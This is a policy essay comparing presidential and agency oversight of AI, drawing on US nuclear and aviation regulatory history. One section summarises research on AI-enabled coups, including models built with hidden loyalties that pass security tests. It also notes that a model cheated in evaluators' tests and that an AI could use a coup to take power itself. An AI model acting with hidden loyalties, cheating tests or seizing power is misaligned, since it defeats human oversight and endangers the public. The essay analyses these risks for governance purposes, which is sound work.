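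Many decisions about AI, such as the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, are easier to reverse. Caution can also do permanent harm, as Mbeki's restrictions on nevirapine did. This premise therefore justifies firm rules for particular decisions, such as whether to publish the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen, but gives much less support to strict rules for AI in general.

Popper's method for improving institutions also addresses part of Plato's complaint. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted governments to change one institution at a time, watch the effects and correct the mistakes. On this view, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be a reasonable first attempt if somebody had the job of replacing it when it stopped working. Popper also accepted that institutions can never fully control the people who work in them.

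### A model of changing leaders

The premises don't establish whether an institution has an advantage, or how large it is. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose we want to know the chance of at least one disaster, meaning a mistake that nobody can undo, in 20 years, or five presidential terms.

Each four-year term has an 80 percent chance of bringing a good leader, under whom the yearly chance of disaster is 1 percent, and a 20 percent chance of bringing a poor one, under whom it is 10 percent. The chance of getting through a term without a disaster is 0.99⁴, or about 96 percent, under a good leader and 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, under a poor one. The weighted average is 90 percent. The chance of getting through five terms is therefore 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance of disaster.

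Now suppose an agency runs a steady 2 percent risk of disaster each year, whoever is president. Its chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, which leaves a 33 percent chance of disaster.

The agency is safer overall, even though it is twice as dangerous as a good leader. The chance that all five leaders are good is only about one in three, and a single term under a poor leader carries a 34 percent chance of disaster, slightly more than the agency's risk over 20 years.

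But the agency's advantage is small. It disappears if the agency's yearly risk is above about 2.6 percent, or if voters choose a good leader seven times out of eight instead of four times out of five. The table shows results under some other assumptions.

| Who oversees AI | Chance of disaster in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Five good leaders in a row | 18% |
| Changing leaders, with an agency that prevents half of their disasters | 24% |
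| An agency with a steady yearly risk of 2% | 33% |
| Changing leaders alone | 41% |
| An agency whose yearly risk rises from 2% to 5% under a poor leader | 41% |
| An agency whose yearly risk rises from 2% to 4% after ten years | 46% |

Relying on an agency is almost no safer than relying on leaders if a poor leader can push the agency around, as Erdoğan did with Turkey's central bank. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, could cause the slow decline in the last row. An institution that decays and doesn't recover can be worse than a series of leaders, since a poor leader at least leaves after a term or two.

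Leaders and an agency together do better than either alone, even though the agency misses half of the disasters. Madison would have expected this result, but it depends on the assumptions that the agency can block a leader's decision and makes no serious mistakes of its own.

The model also leaves out the benefits of AI, so an overseer who banned everything would get a perfect score. Nobody has measured any of these rates for AI. The best evidence on how an agency's risk compares with the alternatives comes from industries that governments have regulated for decades, such as nuclear power, aviation and medicines.

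### When the leader is brilliant

Someone sure that the current president was a good leader could accept the model and still prefer personal oversight until the next election. They would find it harder to answer the argument from abuse of power. A person who oversees AI alone finds out first what the best models can do, decides who else may use them, and can exempt their own use from the rules. If that person wants to keep power illegally, their intelligence makes them more dangerous.

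Popper wrote that even a benevolent dictator would take away everyone else's responsibility, and with it their rights and duties. This objection doesn't depend on the dictator being wicked or incompetent, but not everyone will find it persuasive, particularly if the dictator is preventing a catastrophe.

Leaders who try to seize power have always needed other people's help. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got into the building to vote the decree down within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

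*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy. A head of government or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into its models. Military robots, for example, might then pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

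If the president were the only overseer, no one else would have the right to know what the government's own systems could do, which leads almost directly to the danger of exclusive access. A president also commands the armed forces, and so could replace reluctant soldiers with obedient machines more easily than almost anyone else. The danger of hidden loyalties comes mainly from the companies, because they train the models. The report is therefore also an argument against leaving AI to its developers.

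Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers write and enforce rules against helping with coups, check models for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several groups. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. All these measures require that someone other than the leader can say no. Aristotle noted that sick physicians call in other physicians because they judge their own case poorly, and a president who audited the loyalty of their own AI would have the same problem.

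The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous warfare shows how this could matter well before anyone attempts a coup. If the government removes a supplier's limits on military use, someone else should set limits, and Congress has a much better claim to do so than the officials who want to use the models.

Nuclear weapons are a poor tool for governing a country, which may help explain why American presidents have controlled them since 1945 without any becoming a dictator. A president can't use them to run a tax office, watch the opposition or arrest a judge. Those jobs need thousands of people, many of whom would refuse an obviously illegal order. An AI system trained to obey one person might do all of these jobs, even when the orders were illegal.

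No current AI could replace an army. Today's agents can write software and break into weakly protected networks, but people still drive the tanks and guard the parliament buildings. The risk therefore depends on what future systems can do and how quickly governments adopt them. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup of this kind is close, but a weaker reason to delay making rules, because a leader who already has exclusive access to such systems is unlikely to agree to share it.

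A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong raised a different problem. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, and can't easily use other people to control it. An attempted coup could therefore make it much easier for a system with goals of its own to take power. The commenter added that if the AI took over a country and then handed it to the plotter, that would be some evidence that its training had worked.

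A clever leader might hesitate to hand an army to a model that cheats as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. But this deterrent weakens as developers make models more reliable, because a perfectly obedient AI would be safer for a would-be dictator to use. Developers can reduce the danger by training models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Under Anthropic's published constitution, its Claude models should refuse such requests, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But the protection lasts only as long as nobody who controls the model can train it out.

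The argument from abuse applies to agencies too. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its predecessor for 48 years, until his death in 1972. He kept secret files on politicians, and his agents spied on Martin Luther King Jr. and tried to discredit him. Hoover had expertise and a permanent staff, he was highly independent in practice, and presidents of both parties were reluctant to dismiss him. An AI agency with exclusive access to the most capable models could become just as hard to control, so Congress, the courts and outside testers would need their own ways to find out what it was doing.

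## What does the history of nuclear regulation show?

An agency is worth having only if its mistakes do less harm than those of the leaders it constrains. The United States has had two nuclear regulators, and investigators have documented the mistakes of both unusually well. The first, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), began in 1946 by managing a government monopoly on nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress opened the technology to private companies and left the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

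### A promoter that was also the regulator

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) traces the United States' hurry to develop nuclear power in the 1950s mainly to a fear of falling behind other countries, especially the Soviet Union. The country did not need nuclear plants to meet ordinary demand for electricity. In 1953, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) warned of a "nuclear power race", much as Trump now warns about China and AI. The AEC therefore wanted rules strict enough to prevent an accident, which could have destroyed the industry, but light enough not to frighten investors.

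These aims conflicted in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there wasn't enough information to be confident the reactor could run there safely. But the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had already told Congress that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan, and approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety doubts before the reactor began operating.

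The commissioners weren't indifferent to safety, and their staff expected further tests to answer the panel's questions. The reactor partly melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant, though nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't vindicate the panel, which had complained of missing information but hadn't predicted that fault. However, Congress learned of the panel's doubts only because the dissenting commissioner mentioned them at a hearing. In 1957, Congress established the panel in law and required the AEC to publish its reports on licence applications.

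Congress's atomic energy committee also considered separating promotion from regulation. Its staff advised against this, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people, a familiar problem in AI.

By 1971 the AEC was losing the public's trust. Small-scale experiments had raised doubts about whether emergency systems would cool an overheating reactor core, and the AEC issued interim requirements before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The hearings that followed took 135 days and showed that the AEC's experts disagreed with each other. The final rule made only small, though important, changes to the interim one, so the engineering was probably better than its reputation. Walker and Wellock describe a student who heard a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic and thought the expert sounded convincing,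 but didn't trust him because "he works for the government".

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, giving research and promotion to a new energy agency and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Up to five commissioners lead the NRC, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

### What a licence review takes

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor whose cooling water circulates without pumps. It asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify the design, which would let utilities use it at different sites without repeating the same engineering review each time. During a certification review, NRC staff send the company written questions, audit its calculations and run some of their own. An advisory panel then examines the harder issues, and the commissioners approve a formal rule certifying the design.

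NuScale applied for design certification on 31 December 2016, after eight years of preliminary talks. NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, within the planned 42 months, but the certification rule, the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), took over two more years.

NuScale and the NRC both caused some of the difficulty. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) lists 29 highly challenging issues and reports that NuScale had not finished its design when it applied. The company was still designing its pipes and testing emergency cooling valves. It also made changes because boron, which absorbs neutrons, might move around during an emergency and let the chain reaction restart. The NRC never gave NuScale an estimate of the staff time the company would have to pay for, and NRC reviewers didn't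 always know which parts of the design mattered most for safety.

The NRC reports that six design certifications each took its staff between 108,000 and 257,104 hours, with an average of 179,395. At 1,800 hours a year, the average is about 100 years of work for one person, or 690 years for a leader who spends five hours a week on it. At the NRC's 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average review would cost about $57 million. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, gave a similar figure for NuScale, which expected to pay $55–65 million for its review on top of $12 million for the preliminary talks (NEI, 2018).

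### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The control room had no clear indicator of the valve's position or of the water level around the core. The operators misread what was happening and drastically reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted, though nobody knew this until years later.

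Before he became president, Jimmy Carter spent about a year in the Navy's nuclear submarine programme. In the early 1950s he helped dismantle a damaged reactor at Chalk River in Canada, where he received a year's permitted dose of radiation in 89 seconds. No other president has been as well qualified to judge a reactor accident for himself.

On Friday 30 March 1979, President Jimmy Carter mostly arranged for other people to assess the accident at Three Mile Island. J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) describes how he phoned Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and asked for the best expert in the country. Carter sent Harold Denton, the NRC's head of reactor safety, to the site as his personal representative. He also had a reliable telephone system installed, because the NRC could barely reach its own people at the plant.

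The NRC needed the help, because that morning its headquarters had misunderstood a radiation reading taken directly above the plant's exhaust stack and advised the state to evacuate people up to five miles downwind. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, declined. He had never heard of the official who gave the advice, and he knew that a hurried evacuation can kill people. Readings beyond the site soon proved to be low. Thornburgh had overruled technical advisers and been right, and he did it by asking who they were and what their evidence was. Carter didn't know that Denton had supported the mistaken advice two hours before becoming Carter's representative.

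On Sunday the experts disagreed about a bubble of hydrogen inside the reactor. Roger Mattson, who had consulted national laboratories and universities, brought an estimate that the bubble already held enough oxygen to burn. Victor Stello, the NRC engineer working on the problem at the site, insisted it held no free oxygen. They were still arguing at the airport when Carter's helicopter approached. Denton told the president both views without endorsing either. Carter asked informed questions but did not try to decide who was right.

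By late afternoon, calculations from General Electric and a naval reactor laboratory had confirmed Stello's view. Meanwhile, the four commissioners at headquarters had decided to recommend evacuating everyone within two miles. If Carter had followed the majority of experts that morning, he would have been wrong, and he could not have known this from a year in the Navy. His training helped him see how serious the accident might be and ask for the right person, which is a more modest use of a leader's intelligence than the one Trump described.

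The plant released very little radiation, and studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to it.

### The Kemeny Commission

Carter appointed twelve people to investigate, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, and avoided anyone known for strong views on nuclear power. They had six months and took more than 150 depositions. They concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes, and they blamed the companies and the regulator for the operators' poor training.

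The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* strongly criticizes the NRC, which had kept its old habits after being separated from the promoters of nuclear power. One of its commissioners thought it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC's main inspector for the reactor had completed an inspection shortly before the accident by reading records and interviewing staff, without examining any equipment.

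The NRC concentrated its reviews on parts labelled "safety-related". The valve that stuck open did not have this label because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve did not have it because the first was in front of it.

The NRC had also missed a warning. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio interrupted emergency cooling in a similar way, but one of them closed the second valve in time. An NRC inspector tried for five months to get his superiors to take the incident seriously. He finally went directly to two commissioners, meeting them one week before the Three Mile Island accident. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the NRC, as it stood, was "unable" to provide an acceptable level of safety.

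The President's commission on the Three Mile Island accident recommended replacing the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. Carter's staff objected that this would politicise safety decisions and lose the benefit of open deliberation. In his response, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Carter, 1979), Carter kept the NRC as a commission but proposed giving its chairman more power, especially in emergencies. He also replaced Hendrie as chairman and urged the NRC to resume licensing within six months, while accepting that licensing decisions were up to the NRC.

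The NRC tightened operator training, improved control rooms, set up an office to study incidents across all plants and stationed at least two of its own inspectors at every site. The Project on Government Oversight still complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that some high-priority safety issues had remained open for nearly 20 years. Jack Devanney, by contrast, objects in *TMI Lessons* that reorganising the NRC did nothing to make it care about cheap, clean electricity.

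### The industry inspects itself

The utilities also created their own inspection body in 1979, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends experienced plant staff to examine other companies' plants. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO also ranks the plants from best to worst at a closed meeting of chief executives.

Devanney considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) far more effective than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and attributes this to insurance. Under federal law, all reactor owners contribute to the damages if one of them has a serious accident. A plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American plants did improve greatly, from less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 to about 90 percent by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unexpected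 shutdowns.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC was tightening its rules over the same period. INPO also needed the NRC's legal power. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without seeing enough improvement, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees argued in his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that peer pressure worked partly because the companies knew that the regulator backed it.

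The AI accord of September 2026 relies on companies policing each other, as nuclear utilities did, but it lacks shared insurance and a regulator that can order a shutdown. Utilities also had little reason to hide good safety practices from each other because most had a local monopoly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

### Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had no containment building like the one that held in the radiation at Three Mile Island. Operators had switched off safety systems for a test and then lost control. The first international review, later that year, relied on Soviet accounts and mostly blamed the operators.

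In 1992 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, revised that judgement in a report known as INSAG-7, which put much more weight on the reactor's design. When cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up, and the control rods had graphite sections that could briefly increase the power as the rods went in. Pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore make things worse. Soviet engineers had observed this effect at another plant in 1983, but the designers didn't fix it in time and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous it was.

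INSAG-7, a report on the Chernobyl accident, found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry and judged its regulation ineffective. A separate state safety committee was set up only in 1983, when Chernobyl's fourth reactor was almost finished, and it lacked the power to make the designers correct their work.

The Soviet Union also lacked a free press and independent courts, so we can't tell from Chernobyl how much the weak regulator mattered. Japan, a rich democracy, is a better comparison. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which was much the same conflict of interest that had discredited the AEC. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner.

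### The plants nobody built

People blame a regulator for an accident at a nuclear plant it approved, but rarely for deaths from coal burned because a plant was delayed. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. The figure depends on which fuels would have replaced nuclear power, but even a much smaller one would mean that excessive caution about reactors has killed many people.

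Critics say that the NRC is slow, expensive and hard on newcomers. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, argues that companies with new designs pay for the NRC's inefficiency through its hourly fees, although the public also benefits from the reviews. It asked Congress to cut those fees or cover them from general revenue, and in 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which reduces them for advanced reactors. The NRC usually replies, as in *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), that incomplete applications cost more to review, and NuScale's unfinished pipes support this.

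Review fees are a small part of the cost of a plant. NuScale's planned first plant, in Idaho, was estimated to cost $9.3 billion when its customers cancelled it in 2023, so even $77 million in review fees would have been less than 1 percent of the total. The work needed to satisfy the reviewers is a larger burden. NuScale said its application had taken more than $500 million and two million hours to prepare, though it would have needed much of that engineering anyway.

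The timing also counts against blaming the NRC for everything. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, before Three Mile Island, and the NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987, and that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. Regulation may have caused some of the extra supervision, so these findings reduce the NRC's share of the blame but don't eliminate it.

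### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of ignoring the harm done by excessive caution. He ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules by November 2026, reconsider its radiation limits and reorganise its staff. He also ordered it to cut the work of its advisory panel to the legal minimum. The AEC had tried to keep this panel's doubts about the Detroit reactor confidential.

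Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, without giving a reason, although the law allows dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer. Several hundred of the NRC's roughly 2,800 employees had left by early 2026. When government funding lapsed, the NRC continued its work on the executive order as well as its critical safety work.

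Licensing has become faster. In March 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming after a staff review of about 18 months. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the review rushed and objected that the plant would have no conventional containment building. Some of the speedup began before Trump's executive order. The NRC approved NuScale's second design, a more powerful version of the first, six days after he signed the order. That review took less than two years because the staff already knew the technology.

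Another order signed the same day lets the Department of Energy authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence. The department inherited the AEC's promotional role, so the government has partly undone the 1974 separation of promotion from regulation for these reactors. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for the test reactors and shown them to companies before the public.

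Nobody can yet tell whether faster reviews have made reactors less safe, and a few years without an accident won't settle it. If each American reactor had a severe accident once every 3,000 years of operation on average, the country's 94 reactors would have one about every 32 years. Even if faster reviews doubled that risk, there would still be an 88 percent chance of getting through two years without one. Inspectors' findings and reports of small failures can reveal a decline in safety much sooner, provided that enough experienced people remain to read them.

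### From reactors to AI models

Governments face almost the same conflict between promoting and regulating AI as they did with nuclear power. The US government's AI testers work in the Commerce Department, which exists to help American business, and Trump wants his AI Force to "cherish" the industry as well as watch over it. Kemeny's findings suggest that moving the testers to a separate agency would help less than hoped if the same people kept their priorities.

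Resident inspectors would also suit AI, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. An inspector at OpenAI could check the company's new monitoring in person. A central office could compare small incidents at different companies, something the NRC failed to do after Davis-Besse. The Super Intelligence Force's planned warning system could supply reports of these incidents, but someone would still have to study them.

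The timing of safety reviews matters for both nuclear plants and AI models. The Kemeny Commission criticised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for leaving its full review until companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on construction, because that spending made the NRC reluctant to order major changes. A test just before an AI model's release has the same weakness, because the developer has already paid for the training.

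In other ways, reactors are much easier to oversee than AI models. There are few of them, they stay in one place, and engineers understand the physics well enough to calculate how a core will behave when a pipe breaks. Even so, the NRC and the industry had concentrated on large broken pipes and underestimated what a small stuck valve could do. Nobody can similarly calculate what a new AI model will do in an unfamiliar situation. A regulator can also order the shutdown of a dangerous reactor, but not of a model whose weights are already public.

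NuScale's 42-month review would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and had a more capable model by September. A regulator working at that pace would have to spend most of its time on things that change more slowly than the models, such as a developer's security, monitoring and staff training.

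## What does the history of aviation regulation show?

American companies flew mail and passengers for years before a federal agency checked their aircraft or pilots. A court could award damages after a crash and a prosecutor could charge a reckless pilot, but neither did much to keep badly built aircraft on the ground, and fatal accidents were routine.

According to the history published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying today, industry leaders in the 1920s believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at their urging. Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. The aviation leaders called for regulation because they expected their industry to stay small without it.

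The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and write traffic rules. It also required him to promote air commerce and investigate accidents, so his department had to judge crashes that its own mistakes might have caused. After a crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935, the department mostly blamed the airline, while a Senate committee mostly blamed the department. Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board in 1938, but two years later President Franklin Roosevelt gave accident investigation to a body that also wrote safety rules.

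On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers had no duty to keep aircraft apart in that airspace, and the pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding each other. Air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War. The government put $250 million into modernising air traffic control, but Congress created a single aviation agency only after two more collisions in the spring of 1958, both between civil and military aircraft. President Dwight Eisenhower urged Congress to act quickly and signed the Federal Aviation Act that August.

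The new agency became the FAA in 1967, when Congress moved it into the Department of Transportation. Accident investigators went to a new body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which was at first part of the same department. In 1974 Congress made the NTSB fully independent. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, the reason was that an investigator must be "totally separate and independent" from every other federal agency. The FAA writes the rules, approves the aircraft and employs the air traffic controllers, so an honest investigator will often have to criticise it.

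### Approving an aircraft

A manufacturer with a new design applies to the FAA for a type certificate. They first agree on which rules apply and how the company will show it meets each one, by calculation, ground test or test flight. Engineers then work out what would happen if each system failed. The worse the result, the rarer the failure has to be, and a failure that could destroy the aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 67 years to fly a billion hours.

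If the tests and analyses satisfy the FAA, it issues the type certificate. The company needs a second approval to manufacture the design, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. Years later, the FAA can still order owners to inspect or repair their aircraft, or it can ground every aircraft of that type.

### Reporting and investigating

Airlines must tell the NTSB immediately about accidents and certain serious incidents. Near misses are harder to learn about, because they leave no wreckage and the people involved may prefer to keep quiet. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier, after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

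The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such mistakes, but many pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish a pilot, took over collecting the reports. It removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

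The NTSB also separates learning from blame. It determines the probable cause of an accident but can't fine anyone, and federal law prevents people who sue for damages from using its reports as evidence. Courts, prosecutors and the FAA can still punish the people responsible, using their own evidence. Airlines and manufacturers may not send lawyers to an NTSB investigation, but they lend it their engineers, who know the equipment best. This is a weakness of the system, because it gives a company some chance to influence an inquiry into its own product.

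The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 12,700 it has closed. That figure excludes recommendations that are still open, and it doesn't measure how quickly recipients acted.

### How much safer flying became

Economists usually find it hard to evaluate safety agencies because nobody can observe the accidents they prevent, but aviation at least has a long record of the accidents that happened. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the worldwide risk that a passenger who boards a commercial flight will die in an accident or attack. MIT News reports their figures in *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

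| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Flying became about 39 times safer over the whole period, and the risk roughly halved every decade. Barnett suggests that technology, extensive training and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the NTSB all contributed, but the study does not measure how much each did.

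Technology can't be the whole explanation. Airlines around the world buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers, yet in 2018–2022 the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was 36.5 times the risk in the safest group. Poorer countries also have older aircraft, worse airports and less money for training, so weak regulation accounts for only part of the gap. The comparison also makes American regulators look better than they should, because both 737 MAX crashes happened in the most dangerous group even though the FAA had approved the aircraft.

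The effects of technology and regulation are also hard to separate. Engineers had developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and the FAA made it compulsory on large airliners after the TWA crash. Congress required collision-avoidance systems after two aircraft collided over a Los Angeles suburb in 1986. Many airlines would have bought this equipment eventually, but the rules made reluctant airlines install it too.

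Airlines have their own strong reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers. These incentives work less well when safety costs money now and the crash may never come. Boeing's 737 MAX is the clearest example. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, but the prospect of such a loss had not made the company careful enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing and the FAA for the 346 deaths.

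Boeing had fitted larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions, and added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. The sensor gave false readings on both flights. The Lion Air pilots countered the software more than 20 times before they lost control.

The same Lion Air aircraft had dived in the same way the day before. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't learn about a fix that might have saved them.

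The law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. Delegation makes some sense because the FAA has limited staff and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's aircraft best. Such employees often do more than 90 percent of the work. The FAA was supposed to keep the risky and unfamiliar parts, but investigators concluded that it had delegated some of those too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure". Some of them raised safety problems inside the company but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required it.

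Because Boeing also certified the MAX as a change to the 737, which the FAA first approved in 1967, the plane was exempt from some newer requirements. Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, accused the FAA of regulatory capture. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical and concluded that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have made it safer. But after the first crash, the FAA's draft review found that MCAS complied with the rules, so either the rules or the way the FAA applied them had to be wrong.

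An agency with engineers, data and legal powers can still make a terrible decision, as the FAA did with the MAX. In December 2018 it estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a new version of the software.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must approve the company employees who represent it, and the company may not interfere with their work. Congress let company engineers keep doing this work because the FAA could not have replaced them all. Even after the reform, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's factory practices and the FAA's weak enforcement.

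### Who grounded the MAX?

The Ethiopian aircraft crashed on Sunday 10 March 2019. By Tuesday, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. At 6:10 that evening, the FAA announced that its review provided "no basis" for grounding it. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had phoned Trump that day to assure him that the aircraft was safe. Trump had also complained on Twitter that aircraft were becoming too complex and said he did not want Albert Einstein to be his pilot.

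On Wednesday afternoon Trump announced the grounding himself, shortly before the FAA issued its order. A defender of presidential control could cite this as evidence that a leader can act quickly while officials wait for more data, and that existing law lets him ground the fleet within hours. Trump would also have been right to overrule the FAA on Monday, because it was asking for proof that the aircraft was dangerous when two new planes had already crashed in similar ways.

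However, FAA officials had changed their minds that morning. Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, that the two flights had followed similar paths, and described a part from the wreckage that suggested MCAS could have been active. Bahrami told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he then walked to the acting administrator's office and said they needed to ground the fleet. In the parts of its account that cover the decision, the committee credits this evidence and doesn't mention Trump.

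The foreign regulators deserve more credit than either Trump or the FAA. They had no more access to Boeing than the FAA did, but they acted sooner and made the FAA's position look increasingly strange. Countries that rely on one agency's approval avoid a lot of duplicated work, but they need to be able to disagree with that agency.

### The collision over Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Trump discussed the cause at a White House briefing the next day, before investigators had analysed the flight recorders. In CNN's transcript of the briefing, *President Trump Blames DEI For Midair Collision* (2025), he criticises diversity policies at the FAA and says that controllers must have "the highest level of genius". When a reporter asked how he could already conclude that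 diversity had something to do with the crash, he replied, "Because I have common sense, OK?"

He was less certain at other moments, saying that diversity hiring "just could have been" the cause, that the controller might not be at fault, and that everything was under investigation. He also made some sensible observations, including that the two aircraft should not have been at the same height, that the warnings came very late, and that the helicopter's crew should have seen the jet.

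Trump had heard recordings of the controller and said that in the final seconds the helicopter did "somewhat the opposite of what it was told". The controller had told its crew to pass behind the jet. But the helicopter's cockpit recorder showed that a 0.8-second press of a microphone button on board had blocked those words, so the crew never heard them. The controller had also warned them earlier that the jet was "circling" towards another runway, but that word did not reach the helicopter. Even an intelligent and careful listener could not have learned this from the tower's side of the conversation.

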